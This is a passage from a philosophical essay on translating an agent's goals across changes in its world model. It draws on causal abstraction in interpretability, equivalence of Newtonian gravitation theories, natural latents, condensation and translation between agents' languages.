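Researchers who study the internals of neural networks face a similar difficulty when they ask whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A method called causal abstraction tests this by intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal activity with the activity from another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would after the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the answer is always relative to an alignment, which specifies the parts of the network that stand for the algorithm's variables. Because networks often spread a variable over many neurons, researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates,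 and make the replacement in those coordinates.

This is a much more demanding test than Viteri's condition, because the match has to survive interventions. It still becomes empty if the map can be anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task. They assume that:

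- the possible inputs are countable;
- different inputs produce different activity in every layer;
- some activity in each layer leads to each possible output;
- the network's layers can hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Different inputs produce different activity in a layer, so the activity identifies the input. An arbitrary alignment map can therefore compute any of the algorithm's variables from that activity and write the value into one coordinate, while the other coordinates keep everything that later layers need. After that value is replaced, the inverse map can turn the altered coordinates into activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the alignment map computes the algorithm and the network only has to produce the output.

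Sutter and colleagues then tested whether one can learn such maps in practice. In their first task, a small network receives four vectors and must decide whether "the first equals the second" and "the third equals the fourth" have the same truth value. They compared three kinds of map: leaving the neurons as they are, multiplying by an orthogonal matrix (roughly, a rotation), and applying a reversible neural network. They scored each map by the share of replacements after which the network's output matched the algorithm's. With linear maps, two of the three algorithms they tested aligned noticeably less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally be evidence about where the network keeps its variables. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80 percent even on untrained networks with random weights.

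In the second task, language models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm stores only the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and scored 100 percent on models with random weights. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of the largest model's training, although the model began to master the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps' scores rose roughly with the model's own ability.

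This freedom has limits in practice. In the first task, an algorithm that copies the first vector stayed near 50 percent under all three kinds of map, apparently because the reversible network was too small. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map failed on the new names. Testing on new cases is therefore a partial safeguard, and it would also help an agent that had new cases for which it already knew the right translation.

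Most work in the field restricts the maps to linear ones, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is not enough. Suppose one direction in a layer's activity separates masculine from feminine subjects, and an unrelated direction pushes the next verb towards singular or plural. An invertible linear map can join the two, so that replacing the subject's gender changes the number of the verb. The alignment test then suggests that the model uses "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter", a rule that no competent model of English follows. The paper proves that such maps exist whenever the two directions separate their cases clearly enough, and proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

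The problem also affects more plausible algorithms. Using a slightly extended rotation, researchers found a variable for "carry the one" in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Replacing that variable changed the tens digit correctly. To test whether the model uses the variable, and not only whether a map to it exists, they deleted the two directions involved. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that the model hardly uses the variable, though it isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

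### Which arrows a physical theory admits

Philosophers of physics have debated which maps to count in a case that doesn't involve anyone's goals. In Newtonian gravitation, spacetime is flat, and massive bodies attract one another through a gravitational potential. Geometrized Newtonian gravitation has no gravitational force. Instead, matter curves spacetime, and bodies with no forces acting on them follow the straightest available paths. The two theories predict the same motions. Each Newtonian model corresponds to exactly one geometrized model, but each geometrized model corresponds to many Newtonian ones.

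Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, represents each theory as a category whose objects are the theory's models, here complete histories of a universe, and whose arrows are the maps between models that preserve their structure. Two theories count as equivalent if one can translate between their categories in both directions and lose only the difference between isomorphic models. The translation must also preserve empirical content, which here means the paths that bodies may take under gravity for a given distribution of mass.

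The verdict depends on which maps count as arrows in the Newtonian category. We can add to the gravitational potential a function whose slope is the same everywhere in space at any one moment, and adjust the standard of unaccelerated motion to compensate. This turns a universe with no gravitational pull into one where the pull is the same everywhere, but every body moves exactly as before.

| Arrows in the Newtonian category | Equivalent to the geometrized theory? |
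|---|---|
| Maps that preserve the potential | No |
| Those maps, and maps that change the potential in the way just described | Yes |

Both rows contain the same models, yet the two Newtonian categories are not equivalent even to each other. According to *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018), whether the two theories are equivalent depends on a prior choice about which Newtonian models to treat as equivalent.

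### Whether empirical content can decide

A defender of categorical methods can reply that this prior choice is not arbitrary, because a theory's empirical content justifies the choice of maps. Weatherall gives two reasons for the larger class. No observation, even in principle, could distinguish the models it treats as equivalent, and when matter fills the universe evenly, treating different potentials as different situations leads to contradictions. Weatherall finds these reasons compelling but officially stays neutral in the paper, and grants that the smaller class is closer to how physicists have traditionally thought.

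I find this a good defence for gravitation, but it is less secure as a general method. *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology* (2024) compares theories by the histories they can describe before one imposes their laws. By that standard, the two theories of gravity are still equivalent, given the larger class of arrows. The field and potential formulations of electromagnetism are not, although Weatherall had judged them equivalent.

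Weatherall later worried as well, in *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), that these examples may rely mainly on an unanalysed notion of empirical equivalence, with category theory adding little. Empirical equivalence can also be provisional. Fields and potentials give the same predictions for classical charged matter, but in the Aharonov–Bohm effect a quantum particle responds measurably to a potential in a region where the field is zero. And anyone could make two theories empirically equivalent by restricting which measurements count.

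The arrows may also carry too little information about the models themselves. A category of giraffes can be equivalent to the category of groups if one chooses the arrows between giraffes suitably. In general relativity, with distance-preserving maps as the arrows, many spacetimes have no symmetries, and nothing in the category distinguishes two such spacetimes. An equivalence of the category with itself can swap them and leave everything else alone. An agent that translated its goal along an arbitrary equivalence could therefore replace a universe it wanted with one it didn't want.

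The defence from empirical content works only partly for values. Suppose an agent's goal is that a certain probe should never feel a gravitational pull. The larger class of arrows connects a universe that satisfies this goal to one that violates it, although the probe moves identically in both. Here the goal seems to have rested on a mistake about what gravity is. The painting in the vault is different, because most people would refuse to treat a full vault and an empty one as the same even though the agent can't tell them apart. Using empirical content to choose which maps count therefore means accepting premise 2, that only detectable differences can matter.

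A more promising idea is to use the old goal to choose among the maps, rejecting any notion of equivalence that merges old states with different utilities. A buyer who gives the open machine 1 and the settled machine 0 can then reject trace equivalence, which merges them. But simulation and failures equivalence both keep the two machines apart, so the test rules out neither. Simulation gives the mixed machine 1 because the buyer might get a choice after paying, while failures gives it 0 because the buyer might not. The old utilities fit both answers, because with each old machine it was certain whether the buyer would get a choice.

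## Whether the world can supply the distinctions

The buyer's old utilities did not determine whether to use simulation or failures equivalence, so someone would have to ask the buyer. A defender of the argument from behaviour might think this unnecessary, because the old and new models describe the same world, and some quantities may be so useful for predicting it that every good model has to include them. A goal about such a quantity would carry over to the new model, and nobody would have to consult the agent's values to choose a type, a set of outputs or a class of maps.

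We can judge a proposal of this sort by asking whether it removes a choice that coalgebra left open or only moves it elsewhere. For example, using the old states as outputs determined the matching only because whoever wrote the new model had already supplied it.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives some reasons for optimism that the world can supply the distinctions. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Neural networks contain many variables that people can interpret, and researchers can merge separately trained networks. Learners evidently often arrive at similar distinctions. But babies share their parents' senses, and networks train on text and pictures that people made, so the similarity may come from shared observations as much as from the world. The paper's mathematics is more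 useful here, because it shows when one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains a concept from its own.

### Two agents with the same predictions

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the readings of two instruments, and both give every combination of readings the same probability. Each model also has a latent variable, a quantity that the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to account for what it observes. The two latents may be entirely different. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions on a latent Λ:

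- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so anything one reveals about the other goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. We get nearly the same estimate of the temperature from any two well-separated portions of the gas, and once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about one portion from the detailed state of the other.

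Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate. They prove that Alice can then be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Suppose first that Alice's latent is natural. It equals f₁(X₁), so it also has a value in Bob's model. Fix a value λ of Bob's latent, and let p be the probability, given λ, that f₁(X₁) equals some value a. Since f₂(X₂) always equals f₁(X₁), it equals a with the same probability. X₁ and X₂ are independent given λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal a with probability p². But they are always equal, so this probability is also p. Hence p = p², so p is 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent therefore leaves only one possible value for Alice's, which gives a function g from Bob's values to Alice's. If U is a utility function on Alice's latent, its translation gives λ the utility U(g(λ)).

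The converse holds because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Each mediates between X₁ and X₂, since nothing about a variable is left to learn once we know it. So if Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might have, it must be a function of X₁ and a function of X₂, which is what redundancy means.

The first half of the proof never uses the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. A goal can therefore be about any redundant variable, not just a natural latent, as long as the new model's latent mediates. This helps de Blanc's agent, whose goal is about temperature. If both its models include the readings of two thermometers in the region, the quantum model must have something that accounts for their agreement, and whatever that is determines the reading.

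### A coin thrown two thousand times

Real variables are rarely redundant exactly. The approximate version of the theorem measures the errors in bits. The entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once we know X. It is 0 if X determines Y, and 1 bit if Y is still as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Suppose that, once we know Bob's latent Λ, X₁ tells us at most ε_med bits about X₂. Suppose also that X₁ leaves at most ε₁ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable Λ′, and X₂ leaves at most ε₂. Then

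H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

To see why, suppose someone knows Λ and then learns X₁. This resolves all but at most ε₁ bits of their uncertainty about Λ′. But given Λ, X₁ gives at most ε_med bits of information about X₂, and Λ′ contains at most ε₂ bits that X₂ doesn't. X₁ can therefore resolve at most ε_med + ε₂ bits.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. At first she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly, because the tosses are independent once we know it. The first batch determines its own majority side, and the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that side. Wentworth and Lorell count the larger redundancy error twice and get a bound of about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate gives a bound of 0.058 bits. The uncertainty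 about the first batch's majority side that actually remains once we know the bias is about 0.041 bits, most of it from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half.

Suppose an agent values a win for heads in the first batch, and its new model describes the coin only by its bias. The expected utility is almost exactly 1 for a bias of 0.6 and just under three quarters for a bias of 0.51, which seems a sensible translation. However, measuring errors in bits doesn't account for how much they matter to the agent. A variable that the new model gets wrong one time in a million adds only about 0.00002 bits, even if the agent cares enormously about that case.

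The coin's exact bias is not redundant, because no finite number of tosses determines a real number. Researchers also use a weaker, "stochastic" condition, which requires that once we know one part, knowing the latent doesn't help predict the other. The exact bias fails even this condition, by about half a bit in each direction. Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, used language models and the proof checker Lean to prove a connection between the two conditions, after an earlier proof had turned out to be wrong. For two observables with finitely many values, if some latent approximately satisfies mediation and the stochastic condition, another approximately satisfies mediation and strict redundancy. The total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Others soon reduced this bound to 96 and found that it can't be below 1.948. The guarantee is still weak, since it allows a total error of 0.01 bits to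 become 0.96 bits, nearly the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

### What the agents must already share

These theorems don't require the two models to have the same type or anyone to choose a class of maps. This is progress, because coalgebra left both choices open. Given the probabilities in Bob's model, the function g is unique on every value Bob's latent can take. But the theorems assume that Alice and Bob have the same observables and make the same predictions about them, whereas an agent usually changes its model because its predictions were wrong.

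In the earlier example, a corridor of four places turns out to have five. Suppose the agent counts its steps to the left end, returns to its starting place, and counts its steps to the right end. In the old model the two counts always add up to 3, so either count determines the place, and the place is a natural latent. In the new model they add up to 4.

| New place | Steps to left end | Steps to right end | Old place by the left count | Old place by the right count |
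|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1′ | 0 | 4 | 1 | none |
| 2′ | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3′ | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4′ | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5′ | 4 | 0 | none | 4 |

The goal was to stand at place 4, which is now 4′ by the left count and 5′ by the right count. De Blanc considered the same two answers. The two counts were interchangeable in the old model, so the agent never needed to know which one its goal was about.

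Suppose instead that the shared observables are the readings of two copies of the agent's sensor. The proof requires only that both models imply the copies always agree, which they do, even though the models may disagree about how often the agent sees the right end. The sensor's reading is then a function of the new place, and 5′ gets utility 1. So the agent gets the intuitive answer if someone chooses the sensor readings as observables, but no answer if they choose the step counts. A goal of standing at place 3 doesn't translate using the sensor readings, because places 2 and 3 look the same.

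Even a small disagreement about predictions can give two agents very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same line of research, describes a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output always equals the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a million billion. Fifty bits of evidence, equivalent to correctly predicting fifty coin tosses, would bring either to the other's view. Yet the approximate natural latent in Alice's model is the entire million-bit message, and in Bob's it is empty.

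The post suggests limiting the damage by building the latent by resampling each part given the others. Latents built this way stay close when the predictions are close, though the proved bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. A commenter doubted that there was anything to fix, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up the brain, and perhaps it should. That is a fair point about concepts, but for a goal it means that fifty bits of evidence can leave an agent with nothing in its new model that corresponds to what it wanted.

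The division of the observables into parts also matters. Suppose a greenhouse and a cellar each contain two thermometers that show warm or cold. Thermometers in the same room always agree, and the temperatures of the two rooms are unrelated. If each part contains one thermometer from each room, either part determines both temperatures, and the natural latent is the pair of temperatures. If each part contains both thermometers from one room, the parts are independent. A model with no latent variable then satisfies mediation, so the new model is not guaranteed to represent the greenhouse's temperature.

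A defender can reply that one suitable division is enough. Any model that fully accounts for the agreement of two thermometers in the greenhouse must determine what they show, whatever else it leaves out. This is a good reply for goals about things that leave many traces, such as temperatures or large objects, but this division is suitable because of the goal. The size of the parts also matters. One toss of Carol's coin leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which side the coin favours, so the favoured side is far from redundant when the parts are single tosses.

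Many goals are not about redundant variables. When the vault stays shut, every observation shows a shut door, so no part of the observations determines whether the painting exists. By the converse half of the theorem, Alice can't be sure that Bob's model includes a painting. When the thief puts a photograph in front of the camera, two pictures from the camera determine only whether a painting appears in them. If an agent with the crude sensor has had its motors replaced, it can't determine from any reading which end of the corridor is which.

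When X₁ and X₂ are the agent's percepts, a utility function on a redundant variable is a utility function on percepts. It is also narrower than premise 2 requires, since half of the percepts must be enough to compute it. The observables could instead be the physical states of two regions of space, provided that both models describe those states in the same terms. But the move from classical to quantum physics removed those shared terms.

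### Several latents at once

A natural latent is a single variable, while Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles models with many latents, each attached to the set of observables it helps to account for. A good condensation lets one answer a question about a few observables by looking up only a few latents. *A Summary of Condensation* (2026) shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of an agreement theorem for condensation. Under the general theorem, if two ideal models have the same observables, each latent in one is a function of the latents in the other that are attached to the same set of observables or a larger one. The two models need not have the same latents.

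This extends the guarantee to goals about variables at several scales, such as the position of a tree and the shape of one of its branches. But the theory starts from a list of "given variables" that both agents must have. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski (2026) compares a condensation to a data structure designed for a particular set of queries, and notes that natural latents also depend on given variables. Choosing the queries plays the same role here as choosing the outputs does in coalgebra.

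Even with the observables fixed, the latents may not match one to one. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, considers a random walk, which moves up or down by one at each step. One can model it by recording the position at a step near the middle, then at a step near the middle of each half, and so on. One model might record step 50 where another records step 48. Both models satisfy the independence conditions exactly. The position at step 50 is not a function of the position at step 48, but a few nearby positions recorded in the second model almost determine it. A goal about one old latent thus becomes a goal about several new ones, with some error.

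Eisenstat extends the theory to observations arranged in space by introducing a relation that specifies when one set of observations nearly covers another. This is useful because we learn less about the shape of a large region from a hundred measurements taken close together than from a hundred scattered ones. The theory leaves the choice of relation open, and Eisenstat would prefer one in which that choice was approximately unique.

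### When one language lacks the other's distinctions

Without assuming shared observables, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, study how well any translation could work between two agents who describe the world in different terms. They model each agent by two things: a language, which is a set of statements closed under "and", "or" and "not", and the statements the agent takes to be true. The two agents may also be one agent before and after its awareness changes, as in an ontological crisis.

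In their example, one agent describes the price of oil in steps of 10 dollars and the other in steps of 100 yuan, with 100 yuan worth exactly 15 dollars. The statement "between ¥400 and ¥600" translates exactly, as "between $60 and $90". But "between ¥500 and ¥700" means between $75 and $105, and the dollar language can't divide prices at $75 or $105. So there are two best approximations:

- The **inner translation** is the most general dollar statement that implies the original, "between $80 and $100".
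- The **outer translation** is the most specific dollar statement that the original implies, "between $70 and $110".

A full translation consists of inner and outer translations in both directions. Guerdjikova and colleagues call it consistent if it satisfies three conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Galois | A statement η implies the inner translation of λ exactly when the outer translation of η implies λ | "$80 to $100" implies the inner translation of "¥500 to ¥700", and its own outer translation is "¥500 to ¥700" |
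| Approximation | The inner translation of a statement implies its outer translation | "$80 to $100" implies "$70 to $110" |
| Restricted duality | If λ has an outer translation, the inner translation of "not λ" is the negation of that outer translation, limited to what both agents are aware of | "Not between ¥500 and ¥700" has the inner translation "below $70, or $110 and above" |

The limit in the last condition matters when one agent has never considered some possibility. Suppose an English speaker knows about the platypus, while a Spanish speaker believes that every animal is either a mammal or an egg-layer, but not both. The Spanish "mamífero" then translates to "mammal that doesn't lay eggs". Its negation in Spanish means "egg-layer that isn't a mammal", but the negation of the English translation also includes the platypus. The condition excludes the platypus because the Spanish speaker's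 statements were never about it.

Such gaps can also leave a statement with no outer translation. If the yuan agent knows that oil prices can be negative and the dollar agent thinks they can't, no dollar statement is general enough to cover "below ¥200". If instead the new language includes negative prices and the old one doesn't, the old goal sets no limits on the utility of those prices. Step 5 of the argument from behaviour left the same gap for new behaviours.

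Suppose the goal is a price between ¥500 and ¥700, with utility 1 if the price is in that range and 0 if not, and the agent then adopts the dollar language. The inner translation gives utility 1 to prices from $80 to $100, and the outer translation gives 0 to prices below $70 or at $110 and above. Any utility from 0 to 1 fits the two remaining steps, "between $70 and $80" and "between $100 and $110". Behavioural distance also gave ranges for the corridor, but the ranges here come from the languages and need no discount factor or scale. If the agent had probabilities for prices within each step, it could average the utilities. With all prices in a step equally likely, both uncertain steps would get one half. But the dollar language has no statements about prices within a step, so the probabilities would have to come from outside it.

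Translating a statement there and back doesn't reveal such a range. Guerdjikova and colleagues give an example that we can restate in terms of weather. The old language has "warm" and "cold", and the new one has "hot", "mild" and "cool". Some mild days are warm and others are cold. The inner translation of "warm" is "hot", and the outer translation of "hot" is "warm". The round trip returns the original statement, yet the new language has no exact equivalent of "warm". De Blanc's check that his two maps nearly undo each other can miss this kind of mismatch.

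Guerdjikova and colleagues consider languages in which every set of statements has a most specific common generalisation. They prove that a translation between such languages is consistent exactly when a joint state space underlies it, meaning a single set of states in which the statements of both languages describe events. In that space, the inner and outer translations are the best approximations from inside and outside. The proof does not assume such a space, and the agents need not share a type, outputs or predictions.

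The theorem specifies which translations are coherent, but it doesn't pick one out. The earlier pair of models can be treated as two languages, one with only "heads" and "tails" and the other with only "up" and "down". If the agents agree that nothing else can happen, a joint state space is determined by which of the four combinations, such as heads with up, can occur, as long as each of the four words remains possible. There are seven such state spaces. Two are the opposite pairings that probabilities alone could not choose between. In another, all four combinations are possible, so knowing which word applies in one language rules out nothing in the other.

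All seven satisfy the three conditions. The agents could narrow them down by watching some tosses together while each names the result, but they would then need to agree that they were watching the same coin.
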